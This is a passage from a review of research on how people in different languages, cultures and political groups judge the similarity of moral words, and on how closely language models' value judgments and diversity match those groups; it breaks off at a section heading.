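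Words that belong to two foundations are more informative about similarity. The Japanese word *yujo* (friendship) translates both "amity" and "comrade", and the dictionary lists it under care and loyalty. *Kizu*, also Japanese, can mean a wound (a kind of harm) or a stain (a kind of impurity), so Japanese speakers might judge harm and impurity to be closer than English speakers do. But two senses of a word don't always seem alike. The English word "bank", for example, can mean the side of a river or a business that lends money. The English list also has overlaps, such as "impair", which counts as both harm and impurity.

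The choice of translation could affect a similarity study as much as any cultural difference. The dictionary translates "loyal" as both *chusei* and *seijitsu*. *Chusei* also translates "allegiance" and falls under loyalty and authority, while *seijitsu* also translates "honest" and falls under fairness and purity. Participants would probably place *chusei* near authority and *seijitsu* near honesty. A researcher could then report that the Japanese understand loyalty as obedience, or as sincerity, depending on which word the translator picked.

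Assigning a word to only one category in a dictionary can also remove overlaps that matter. The Japanese word *mamoru* translates "protect", "defend" and "obey", so it fits both care and authority. Three native speakers assigned it to care alone because they considered protection its core meaning. This is reasonable for counting words, but it hides a link between protecting and obeying that Japanese speakers might use when they judge similarity.

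To check the dictionary, Matsuo and colleagues asked 386 Japanese people to describe situations that upheld or violated each foundation. People mostly used words from the dictionary's list for that foundation, which shows that the lists work as intended. But participants had first read an explanation of each foundation, so the test can't show whether they would have divided morality that way on their own. The number of words people used from a list was also barely correlated with how strongly they endorsed the foundation, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.12.

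Fairness may be especially hard to translate. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that many languages have no equivalent of the English word "fair". In French, *juste* covers much of what English divides between "fair" and "just". If she is right, translators of "fairness" must choose a word closer in meaning to justice, equality or honesty, and that choice could change which other words people judge similar to it.

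When a language has no single word for a concept, a similarity study that shows people single words has a problem, because it leaves no room for explanations. Speakers can otherwise express the concept in a phrase, a view that Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023), in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, trace to the linguist Roman Jakobson, among others. For example, a French speaker can explain what an English speaker means by a fair referee.

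Rissman and colleagues also tested whether having a word for a category makes its members seem more alike. They chose ten English and ten Chinese category nouns that seemed to have no common equivalent in the other language. For example, English "beverages" covers wine, coffee and juice, while Chinese has separate words for alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. Chinese *tiaoweipin* covers anything that seasons food during cooking, such as pepper, sugar and soy sauce.

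In the main task, one person gave a clue to three words in a grid, and another speaker of the same language tried to pick them out. People did better when their language had a noun for the category, and the advantage came entirely from clues that used the noun. But having the noun made no measurable difference to people's similarity ratings. For example, having the word "beverage" apparently doesn't make English speakers find wine and juice more alike.

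This is evidence against a strong effect of vocabulary on similarity judgments, at least for familiar objects. The test may have understated the effect, because some of the vocabulary gaps were small. For one English category and four Chinese ones, people thought the items fitted a close translation in the other language just as well. The effect could also be different for moral words, because people learn what loyalty covers largely from how others use the word, whereas they know pepper and sugar from the kitchen, whatever their language calls them.

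### Comparing a word's neighbours across languages

Researchers can use text to compare many languages without collecting ratings in each. They can check whether a word has the same neighbours in two languages, where neighbours are the words with the most similar embeddings. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because the numbers in one language's embeddings don't correspond to those in the other's.

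Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, did this for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using embeddings learned from each language's Wikipedia. For each word and each pair of languages, they

1. found the word's closest neighbours in the first language, considering only words with a translation in the second
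2. correlated the word's similarities to these neighbours with the similarities between the translations
3. repeated this with the languages reversed and averaged the two correlations.

For example, the three closest neighbours of English "beautiful" were "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). In French, the similarities of *beau* to the translations of these words were 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The correlation depends on whether the French numbers rise and fall with the English ones, not on how high they are. For these three neighbours alone, it would be about 0.16. The method resembles RSA, except that it compares part of one row of the similarity matrix at a time instead of the whole matrix.

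| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather | 0.12 |

These scores are low partly because the method is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using embeddings from two different collections of text, the average alignment was only 0.53. The score of 0.37 for "dog" therefore understates how closely the word's meaning aligns across languages.

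Alignment also correlated only moderately with human ratings of how similar translations are, at 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. When the researchers averaged the Dutch–English pairs within 15 subject areas, the correlation rose to 0.60. The method is therefore more useful for identifying which kinds of words translate well than for measuring whether a particular word such as "loyalty" means the same in Dutch and English.

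Numbers and family terms may align well because each set has a simple internal structure. Counting systems fix how "five" relates to "ten", and a few features, such as sex and generation, separate "mother" from "father" and "daughter". Moral words would probably align less well because the relations between them, such as that between loyalty and purity, can't be derived from a few features that every language shares.

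Meanings aligned better between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures. Thompson and colleagues measured cultural similarity from 92 traits unrelated to language, and the link remained when they controlled for geographical distance and the languages' shared history. This suggests that some of the differences in meaning are real, because random errors would not depend on cultural similarity. But people from similar cultures may write about similar subjects, and that alone would make their languages' embeddings more alike.

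### Abstract words and links between subjects

Moral vocabulary is nearly all abstract, so it matters whether abstract words differ more between languages than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues found no clear relation between a word's concreteness and how closely its meaning aligns across languages. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) found that abstract words do differ more.

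Lewis and colleagues compared 35 languages using 10,000 words. They split the words into ten groups, from most abstract to most concrete, and measured how well the distances between words matched across languages. More concrete groups matched better, with a correlation of 0.82 between concreteness and match. This correlation is based on only ten group averages, so it shows a steady trend but not how much concreteness matters for any particular word. Lewis and colleagues say that concreteness explains only part of the variation.

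The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Thompson and colleagues chose words that should be easy to translate and looked only at each word's nearest neighbours. Lewis and colleagues sampled words more widely and compared nearly 50 million pairs, most of them far apart in meaning. The wider sample is a better guide to moral words because many of them would not be on a list of easily translated everyday words. An earlier analysis of about 1,000 meanings in 55 languages also found that words for politics and emotions varied considerably, although words for food and animals did too.

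Lewis and colleagues also found that relations between words vary less across languages when the words belong to the same subject than when they belong to different subjects. Words about the sky tend to group together across languages, and so do words about religion, but the distance between the two groups varies. If moral words form a single subject, people may agree fairly well about how loyalty relates to fairness but disagree about how purity relates to hygiene, sex or worship. A similarity study that uses only moral words would then miss much of that disagreement.

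Lewis and colleagues also analysed a second set of texts that needed no translation. These were English essays that 38,500 people with these 35 native languages had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Although the writers answered questions from the same set, their essays differed by native language, and the main patterns matched those from Wikipedia. The differences between native languages were smaller among writers with higher scores. Lewis and colleagues conclude that even successful bilinguals think with "semantic accents" from their first language. The accents may also come from country and schooling, which people with the same first language often share.

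### What a word brings to mind

In a free-association test, people see a word and write down the first words that come to mind. Researchers can estimate how similar two words are by measuring how much the responses to them overlap. If two groups give the same responses to "authority", but one group's responses to "loyalty" overlap more with those responses, the two words are rated as more similar for that group.

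| Response | "Loyalty", group 1 | "Loyalty", group 2 | "Authority", both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Duty | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Flag | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Boss | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The cosine similarity of "loyalty" and "authority", calculated from these counts, is 0.35 for the first group and 0.58 for the second. Members of the second group more often think of duty and the flag when they see "loyalty", which brings it closer to "authority". Participants didn't use a rating scale, so habits such as avoiding its ends can't explain the difference.

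Some word association studies record who gave each answer. In 2017, Aparna Garimella, Carmen Banea and Rada Mihalcea collected responses to about 300 words from more than 800 people in India and the United States. The responses differed significantly between the two countries and between men and women. The Small World of Words project has collected responses to over 12,000 English words and records details such as age and gender. Researchers could use such data to build similarity matrices for moral words and compare them between groups. They would need many responses to each moral word from every group, because rare responses make the similarities unstable.

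Word associations can be misleading evidence of similar meaning. "Loyalty" makes many people think of dogs, which are an example of loyalty but not close to it in meaning. People also often answer with opposites, so "harm" and "care" could seem alike because each brings the other to mind.

Word associations in political speech can also differ from those of ordinary people. The 324 Democrats and Republicans who sorted 50 political words also gave associations to 53 such words. They tended to connect "family" with love and home, and "education" with school and teachers. Participants in a 1998 American study had given very similar answers. In the candidates' debate speeches, however, Hillary Clinton's use of "education" was closest to "women" and "family", and Donald Trump's was closest to "money" and "Democrat".

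### Party differences in text

The same team's main text analysis used primary debates from the 2000, 2008 and 2016 US presidential elections. The team trained embeddings on the speeches and built a similarity matrix of 135 political terms for each party in each election. The matrices differed more between parties than within a party over time, and the difference between parties was larger when the elections compared were further apart. Republicans were also more consistent from one election to the next than Democrats.

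These results are based on little text by the standards of word embeddings. A term needed only five uses to enter the analysis, so a few passages could determine its neighbours. The researchers could have judged how much of the party gap was noise by splitting each party's speeches in half and comparing the halves. Most of the terms were also political, such as "education", "military" and "health care", and the speakers were a small number of politicians who wanted to win votes.

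In a much larger study, *Moral consensus and divergence in partisan language use*, Rim, Berman and Leong (2023) found that the two sides agree closely. They trained embeddings on about 294 million Reddit comments and 6.7 million news articles, then measured how closely each source associated words related to seven political topics, such as abortion and immigration, with morality or immorality. The average rank correlation between liberal and conservative sources was 0.96, but the remaining differences were regular enough to identify a source's political side with more than 85 per cent accuracy.

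Both findings can be true because small differences add up over many words. Suppose words' moral scores have a standard deviation of 1. For each word, the liberal and conservative averages differ by 0.2, with liberals higher on some words and conservatives on others. Individual sources vary around their side's average with a standard deviation of 0.15. A liberal and a conservative source would then correlate at about 0.96, and two sources on the same side at about 0.98. Guessing a source's side from its scores would be correct 75 per cent of the time with one word, 91 per cent with four and 98 per cent with nine.

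The correlation of 0.96 is therefore the better guide to how different the two sides are overall, and the classification accuracy shows that the differences are not random. But the correlation may overstate agreement about contested words. It will be high if both sides connect words for violence with immorality and words for helping people with morality, even if they disagree about abortion.

Rim and colleagues measured whether political words are nearer to "moral" or to "immoral", which probably reflects what people approve of as well as what the words mean. Their study, too, didn't measure how similar moral words are to each other.

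### The same moral word in different contexts

Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, looked directly at how politicians use moral words. They collected 349 speeches from the US and the UK, dating from 1932 to 2020, and found the sentences that contained words from a moral dictionary. Politicians on the left and right used words from each foundation about equally often. Kraft and Klemmensen then removed the moral word from each sentence and built an embedding from what remained, as a rough record of what the sentence was about. For each foundation they calculated

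D = average similarity within a party − average similarity between parties

A positive D means politicians use words such as "loyal" or "fair" in contexts more like their own party's than the other party's. The comparisons were only between sentences from different speeches, so a single speech's theme could not raise D.

In the US speeches, there was evidence that D was above zero only for loyalty, and it fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. In the UK, the clearest difference was over fairness. In party conference speeches, British politicians also differed over care, loyalty and authority. In 1,000 email newsletters that US senators sent in 2020, D was above zero for all five foundations and largest for fairness. Democratic and Republican senators used fairness words about equally often, so counting words would have missed the difference over fairness.

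Kraft and Klemmensen interpret these results as a contest over what moral values mean, but their own example shows why this is hard to establish. In a 2016 presidential debate, Clinton said that the wealthy should pay their fair share of tax. Trump also spoke of paying a fair share, but in reference to NATO countries' defence spending. Because the contexts are very different, the method treats this as a difference in meaning. Yet both candidates seem to mean the same thing by "fair share", that everyone should contribute what they reasonably owe, though they disagreed about who was failing to do so.

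The debates as a whole were a partial check on this problem, because both candidates answered the same questions. In them, the parties differed most over care, though that difference again fell short of statistical significance. The difference over loyalty was small and could easily have been chance, so the loyalty difference in American speeches may have come partly from the subjects speakers chose. But there were few debates, so a real difference might not have shown up.

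Another method, which averages all the contexts of a word within each party, produced significant differences for every foundation in every type of text. Kraft and Klemmensen reasonably consider this an overestimate, because the method ignores how much members of the same party differ from each other.

### Subject, audience and writers

A word's embedding reflects both its meaning and the subjects people use it to discuss. *Similar Moral Values, Different Agendas* analysed about 1.6 million posts by members of Congress and found that their use of moral language depended on the issue. If one party uses "protect" mostly about borders and the other mostly about health care, the word will have different neighbours in each party's embeddings even if everyone defines it the same way. Events can also change a word's neighbours. An earlier comparison of State of the Union addresses found that "security"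 was linked to the military in George W. Bush's speeches and to jobs in Barack Obama's. Bush was president when terrorism was the main concern, and Obama when the economy was, so the difference may have had little to do with party.

*Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* examined politicians' tweets from 2016 to 2018 and speeches in Congress from 1981 to 2017, and found that both parties used more moral language when they had less power. A study that covered only a few years could therefore mistake an effect of being out of power for a lasting difference between the parties.

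Measures based on text also mix similarity in meaning with other kinds of connection. In *The (moral) language of hate*, Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues (2023) analysed embeddings in 25 languages and found that ethnic and other slurs were linked to the vocabulary of loyalty. Few people would say that a slur and a word about loyalty are similar in meaning, but both occur when people write about their own group and its supposed enemies.

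Researchers who studied comments on television networks' YouTube videos reported in The Conversation that Fox News viewers write about Black Lives Matter much as CNN viewers write about the Ku Klux Klan. The two audiences agree on what the names refer to but express similar hostility towards different groups, and the method counts this as a similarity in meaning.

What people write also depends on their audience. Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2024), in *Moralizing Partisanship When Surrounded by Co-Partisans Versus in Mixed Company*, studied more than a million Reddit users. They trained separate embeddings on what each political side wrote in its own forums and in non-political forums with a mixed audience. They scored every word on how right-wing and how moral it was, then correlated the two scores. Right-wing users linked their own side with morality more strongly in their own forums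 (0.40) than in mixed ones (0.12). For left-wing users, the link was about 0.25 in both settings.

Mamakos and colleagues think right-wing users probably hold back around people with different politics because they fear criticism, though the study can't establish the cause. Whatever the reason, the same people would appear to connect the words differently depending on which of their comments a researcher collected. A rating task can reduce this problem by letting people answer privately.

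The writers in such studies are also unusual. Mamakos and colleagues counted people as right-wing only if they had written at least ten comments in right-wing forums and none in left-wing ones, and applied the reverse rule to left-wing users. This makes the two sides easy to tell apart but leaves out people who comment in both kinds of forum. Most people with political opinions never post about them, and they may understand loyalty or fairness quite differently from those who do.

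## How language models compare with varied human groups

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares a model's similarity matrix for moral or value words with those of several human groups. Kwon and colleagues made such a comparison for emotion words. For moral words, the only evidence is indirect and comes from how models rank values, answer surveys and dilemmas, interpret stories, and judge animals and politicians.

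A model could resemble one particular group, give answers that vary less than people's do, or be able to describe other groups when asked. Any of these could be true without the others, but discussions of this evidence often conflate them. Similarly, a Dutch novelist may hold typically Dutch views, give the same opinions whenever anyone asks, and still write convincing Egyptian characters.

### Comparing whole structures of values

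*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison because it applies RSA to people and models over the same items. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements. Participants therefore judged which statements mattered most, not which were alike.

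The researchers found three viewpoints among the 35 people, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. They gave each statement three coordinates, one for its place in each viewpoint's typical ranking. Two statements are close together if every viewpoint ranks them about equally.

The models' coordinates came from a different calculation. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. The researchers then summarised the rankings with principal components analysis, which normally describes how the runs differ. Statements would then get similar coordinates if their ranks rose and fell together from run to run, which differs from three groups of people ranking them equally high. This difference in method could partly explain a low correlation between the human and model structures.

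Some models gave almost the same ranking every time. When a model's rankings varied too little to analyse, Zheng and colleagues treated the structural score as undefined and instead reported the highest correlation between the model's average ranking and any of the three human viewpoints. This score is easier to interpret and comes closer to measuring which people a model resembles.

Zheng and colleagues report that structural scores differed considerably between model families, that the wording of the prompt mattered, and that a model with a good overall score could still show poor agreement about particular kinds of values. Their human reference barely changed when they left out any one participant. However, another 35 people might not produce the same three viewpoints, and only five people defined the third. The researchers treat the result as a reference for this sample, not as universal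 morality.

Other structural studies compare models with a theory instead of with people. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts a direction inside a model for each of Schwartz's ten values. Two dimensions captured 72.5 per cent of the variation among the ten directions and grouped the values much as Schwartz's circle does. *Teaching Values to Machines* also compares maps of models' values with the circle. A good fit can't show which people a model resembles, since Britons and Brazilians both fitted the circle well.

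Li and colleagues compared 23 open models with a single pooled set of human judgments. In each model, they measured how close each action lay to the most typical actions in its moral category, such as harm or loyalty, and correlated this with how typical the action was according to the human judgments. Even at each model's best layer, the correlations averaged only 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. These figures don't show how far the models are from any group of people, because each action's typicality came from a single annotator, and a second annotator might also have agreed only moderately with the first.

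The same analysis found that models don't always separate virtues from vices. The average cosine similarity between typical examples was −0.75 for sanctity and degradation, but 0.65 for authority and its opposite, subversion. This may be because stories about obeying a boss and stories about defying one share a subject. Researchers comparing models with human groups would need to check whether a model's similarities reflect such shared subjects more than moral meaning.

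### Which people a model resembles

The best-known evidence that language models resemble one part of humanity is now dated. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues, compared a GPT model's answers to psychological measures with large-scale data from many countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people resembled the model, with a correlation of −0.70. The researchers also described the model's answers as an outlier in the cross-cultural data, so the model could resemble Americans more than other people without resembling them closely.

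Later work has partly supported this picture. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) compared the moral foundation scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo with questionnaire answers from 100 people in each of six languages. GPT-4o-mini came relatively close to the human answers, but no model matched them fully. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2026 study that still found gaps between Western and non-Western countries when it compared models with global values surveys. All of these studies concern which values people and models endorse, not how similar they judge moral words to be.

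Farid and colleagues tested whether a model's moral judgments change with the language of the prompt. Their study, since revised to include newer models, covers 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3, OLMo 2, Mistral, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The models judged moral dilemmas in six languages. One dataset, UniMoral, includes judgments from speakers of each language, so the researchers could compare a model's answers in Hindi, for example, with those of Hindi speakers. They scored the models with weighted F1, a measure of correct classification on which 1 is perfect.

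| Prompt language | Match with that language's speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

These scores could mean that the models share English speakers' morality, or that they are worse at Hindi and Arabic. If a question has two equally common answers, a model that always gives the same one scores 0.33. The Hindi result may therefore reflect the models' failure at the task more than their moral outlook. Speakers of some languages may also have agreed less with each other, which would make their majority judgments harder to predict.

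Another dataset makes it even less likely that cultural resemblance alone explains these results. Its questions and answers came from China, and the researchers translated the questions into the other languages. Models matched the Chinese answers best when prompted in Russian (0.51), and did slightly better in English than in Chinese.

Farid and colleagues also had another model label the ethical theory behind each explanation that Qwen3.5-27B, the best-performing model, gave for its answers. They checked a sample of 40 against an expert's labels. Reasoning about consequences was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. The models' choices had little relation to the moral foundation scores of the people who judged the same dilemmas. Endorsement of care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no foundation predicted them in Arabic,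 Chinese or Hindi.

None of this evidence suggests that prompting a model in a language makes it judge as that language's speakers do, though failing to find a statistical relation doesn't prove there is none. The evidence does support the more modest claim that models' answers about values have tended to fit Western or English-speaking people best. For similarity judgments, the only direct support is Kwon and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched English speakers better than Korean speakers on emotion words.

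### Simulating a population

A model can match a group's average without matching its variety. To test for this, Murthy and colleagues simulated populations of people with five pairs of open models, each model having 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had gone through an extra stage of alignment training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people or other AI systems prefer.

| Without the extra training | With it | Whose preferences |
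|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | Starling | AI |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | People |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | AI |

The researchers tried two ways of making the simulated people differ. One was to raise the temperature from the model's default to 1.5 or 2.0, and the other was to put a different text before each question. The text was either a persona (a person's race, gender, home town, age and occupation), a passage on an unrelated topic, or the same kind of passage with its words scrambled. They used the last two to test whether any unusual text would work as well as a persona.

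In the first task, people had seen 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and clicked on the colour they most associated with each. They did this twice. The models named a colour code twice for each word, and each population had 150 simulated people. For one word, the diversity score is the average over all the people of

|W − B| / √2

where W is the distance between one person's two colours and B is the average distance between different people's colours. If one person's choices are 20 apart and different people's are 40 apart, that person contributes 14.1. As with repeated similarity questions, the aim is to separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person. The human average was 15.82, and no model reached it.

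The formula also counts some randomness as diversity. Suppose everyone has the same vague idea of the colour of "obligation", and two colours drawn from it are 30 apart on average. One person's choices may happen to be 10 apart and another's 50. Each person then contributes 14.1 to the diversity score, although their ideas are identical. This flaw makes the models' low scores more convincing, because random answers alone could have raised them.

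The second task repeated the comparisons of animals and politicians that Marti and colleagues had given to Americans, and used the same kind of clustering. The score was the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of a word. For people, it averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. These values are hard to reconcile with Marti and colleagues' finding of 5 to 13 clusters per animal, which would make a single shared concept very unlikely. The scores are therefore safer for comparing populations than for judging how many concepts a population has.

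For most models, the probability of more than one concept was very low. A few models without the extra alignment training reached the human level, so Murthy and colleagues' claim that no model matched human diversity is strictly true only for the colour task. People were also clearly more divided over politicians than over animals, while the models' populations generally were not. Murthy and colleagues suggest that developers may have aimed alignment training particularly at political subjects.

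Models with the extra alignment training were less diverse in both tasks, though the Gemma pair was a partial exception in each. The estimated effect was −0.495 on the colour score and −0.079 on the probability of more than one concept. If the colour effect is in the same units as the score, it is small compared with the human average of 15.82, and most of the gap between models and people must have another cause. The effect on the concept probability is larger relative to the human scores.

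Murthy and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences and training on AI preferences both reduce diversity, but their evidence is better for AI preferences. They had only one pair of models for testing the effect of human preferences, the original Llama 2 and the version trained on those preferences, and they had to leave the original out of both tasks because it gave too many unusable answers. This left them with no direct before-and-after comparison for training on human preferences, which was the basis of the chat models that most people used at the time.

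Raising the temperature was unlikely to create a varied population, because every simulated person at a given temperature receives the same prompt and is a random draw from the same source. A higher temperature makes each simulated person less consistent without giving any of them a different idea of a finch. It also produced many incoherent answers.

The study supports the claim that small models from 2023 and 2024 varied less than Americans did, at least on these tasks. It didn't test moral words or larger models. Farid and colleagues cite a newer study on morality, by Russo and others (2026), which found that models reproduce people's moral judgments better when people agree than when they disagree, and that models express a narrower range of values than people do.

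### The moral of the story in 14 languages

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared people and models on a more open task. They took a plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries and had software translate each into all 14 languages. Then 588 people, three per version, each wrote the moral of the story. For a Korean novel, a German-speaking reader wrote that fate takes strange paths, and a Dutch-speaking reader wrote that fate always finds you.

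The researchers measured how similar two morals were by the cosine between their embeddings, not by human judgment. Morals that people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average for morals in the same language was only 0.011 higher (p = 0.054). The paper's full regression results instead give a gap of 0.010 with p = 0.005, so it is unclear whether the gap meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Either way, the gap is tiny compared with the standard deviation of similarities between same-language pairs, which was 0.15, about 14 times as large.

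Two people who read the story in the same language therefore disagreed almost as much as two who read it in different languages, so nearly all the variation was between individuals. The study could have missed larger cultural differences because it had only one story per country and three readers per version, and because embeddings may not capture subtle differences in outlook. Translation could also have blurred these differences, although Wu and Piper found no measurable effect of translation on similarity.

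Seven models then wrote one moral for each version. The table shows how similar a model's morals were, on average, to people's morals in the same language and to its own morals in other languages. The first row shows the similarity between different people's morals.

| Source of morals | With people, same language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 |
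| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Aya (8B) | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Aya (35B) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.34 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o and Gemini resembled individual people slightly more than people resembled one another. This is what one would expect of answers near the middle of human opinion. Suppose each person's moral combines a shared part c with an individual part e that is unrelated to anyone else's:

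x = √s × c + √(1 − s) × e

If x, c and e all have length 1, the cosine between two people's morals is s, and the cosine between the shared part and either person's morals is √s. Since s is 0.43, an answer at the exact centre would have a similarity of about 0.66 with everyone. The two models' similarity of 0.47 is well below that. This calculation is rough, because even unrelated sentences usually have some similarity in embeddings.

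All seven models varied less across languages than people did. (Wu and Piper's discussion mentions two small models that varied more, but their detailed results don't show any.) GPT-4o's morals were 0.26 more similar across languages than people's were. If the model reproduced cultural differences as large as the human ones, its similarity across languages would fall by only about 0.01. This suggests that most of the missing variation is ordinary disagreement between individuals, though Wu and Piper describe it as cultural flattening.

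The comparison also sets one model against hundreds of people. A single person who wrote all 14 versions would probably repeat herself too. One moral per version can't show whether a model responds to culture. Researchers would need to run the model several times in each language and check whether its morals differ more between languages than between runs in the same language.

In a survey covering five of the stories, people in all 14 language groups chose between pairs of morals. They generally preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by other people, even when the human moral came from their own culture. When both morals were human, they slightly preferred the one from their own culture. Readers' preference for a model's morals is therefore poor evidence that the model represents their group, since people who would each have written something different can still like the same well-phrased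 consensus.

Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini label which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. By GPT-4o's labels, 36 per cent of human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with about 3 per cent of the models' morals. By Gemini's labels, the figures were 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The size of the gap depends heavily on the labelling model, but in both sets of labels, the models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than human morals did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often. This suggests that researchers studying similarity judgments should check whether a model reproduces unusual views of a moral word as well as the popular one.

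### Describing how countries differ

Another test is to ask a model what people in a particular country think and check the result against surveys. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, did this with GPT-2, OPT-125M, BLOOM, and the smallest version of Qwen. They gave each model pairs of sentences, such as one saying that divorce is always justifiable in a certain country and one saying that it is never justifiable there, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. They then compared the scores with World Values Survey answers on 19 moral topics in 55 countries.

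On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance of the countries' survey averages was 0.075 for a typical topic. For the models it was between 0.004 and 0.021, so they greatly understated how much countries differ. The models' answers about whether two countries held similar views on a topic were right about half the time, no better than guessing. These results are not evidence about current systems, because the largest of the models had 774 million parameters and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

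*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, added larger models. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the World Values Survey at 0.50 and with a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries at 0.62. GPT-3.5 did about as well, at 0.54 and 0.57. Size alone didn't guarantee agreement with the surveys, since Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had correlations of −0.33 and −0.60. The researchers had to ask the OpenAI models for a numerical rating instead of measuring probabilities, so those results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

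A correlation of 0.50 combines differences between countries with differences between topics, so it doesn't by itself show that a model captures cultural differences. A model can do well just by rating theft as worse than divorce for every country, because people everywhere condemn theft more. In this invented example, the model gives both countries the same scores.

| Topic | Survey, country A | Survey, country B | Model, both countries |
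|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Divorce | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Contraception | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Across the six combinations of country and topic, the model's ratings correlate with the surveys at 0.93, although they don't reflect any differences between the countries. A better test would check whether the model ranks the countries correctly on each topic. The correlations for GPT-4o and similar models therefore show that they can identify which acts people generally condemn, but not how well they can predict differences between countries.

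Another problem is that the researchers in both studies recorded "don't know" and other missing answers in the World Values Survey as 0, although respondents rated each act on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). If a tenth of a country's respondents gave no answer about abortion and the rest averaged 5, the country's average would fall to 4.5. Countries where people avoid sensitive questions would look more disapproving than they are, and a model that described them correctly would score lower.

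No model in the second study did well in every country. Falcon-40B matched the Pew answers well in parts of the Middle East but not in some other regions. This slightly weakens the idea that every model simply has Western views, although a model can describe Egyptian opinion correctly without sharing it. Farid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ramezani and Xu that separately tested the ethics built into models and the models' inferences about cultural norms in 75 countries. The two didn't match, and both had greater limitations outside the West.

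### Answering as a member of a group

Many researchers now want to use models in place of survey participants. They often tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person, which is called persona prompting. The model's answers then need to match the spread of opinion as well as the average. If 60 per cent of a country's people find divorce acceptable, a model that answers as a hundred of its citizens and calls divorce acceptable every time matches the majority view but shows none of the disagreement.

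Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) warn that language models flatten real social groups, making their members look more alike than they are. Murthy and colleagues report that Wang's team tried persona prompts and higher temperatures, but the models still misrepresented and flattened marginalised groups. Santurkar and others (2023) found that telling models to answer as members of particular groups didn't make their answers match those groups' responses in opinion polls.

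The populations that Murthy and colleagues simulated support the same conclusion. Personas that varied in age, race and occupation increased diversity less than irrelevant or scrambled passages did. Much of the added variety is therefore probably noise. Demographic details may also be the wrong ones to vary, since people of the same age, race and job can have quite different ideas of a politician. Murthy and colleagues doubt that such labels capture why people's concepts differ.

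The story study is a newer test with larger models. Wu and Piper told each model to imagine being a native speaker who had grown up in the relevant country, but the models' morals for the stories were still far more alike than people's. Some of this similarity may come from the prompt, because Wu and Piper also told the models, but not the human participants, to express values that were "important and widely accepted in your culture". When they wrote the prompts in each story's own language instead of English, Gemini's morals became more varied across languages and GPT-4o's became less varied.

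To test persona prompting on moral words without relying on demographic labels alone, researchers could give a model one person's answers to some similarity questions, have it predict that person's other answers, and repeat this for everyone in a group. If the simulated similarity matrices differed from one another as much as the real ones did, and each resembled that of the person it simulated, the model would have captured how people in the group differ and not just added noise. No current evidence shows that a model told only to answer as a Brazilian or a conservative can do this.

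## Choosing which people a model is compared with, and what an average hides

Researchers who compare a model with people must decide whose judgments to use, and they often average everyone in their sample. This works well if people judge the similarity of moral words in much the same way. If they don't, a model can score well by matching an average that may not reflect the judgments of any group or person in the sample.

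### How far an average lies from the groups in it

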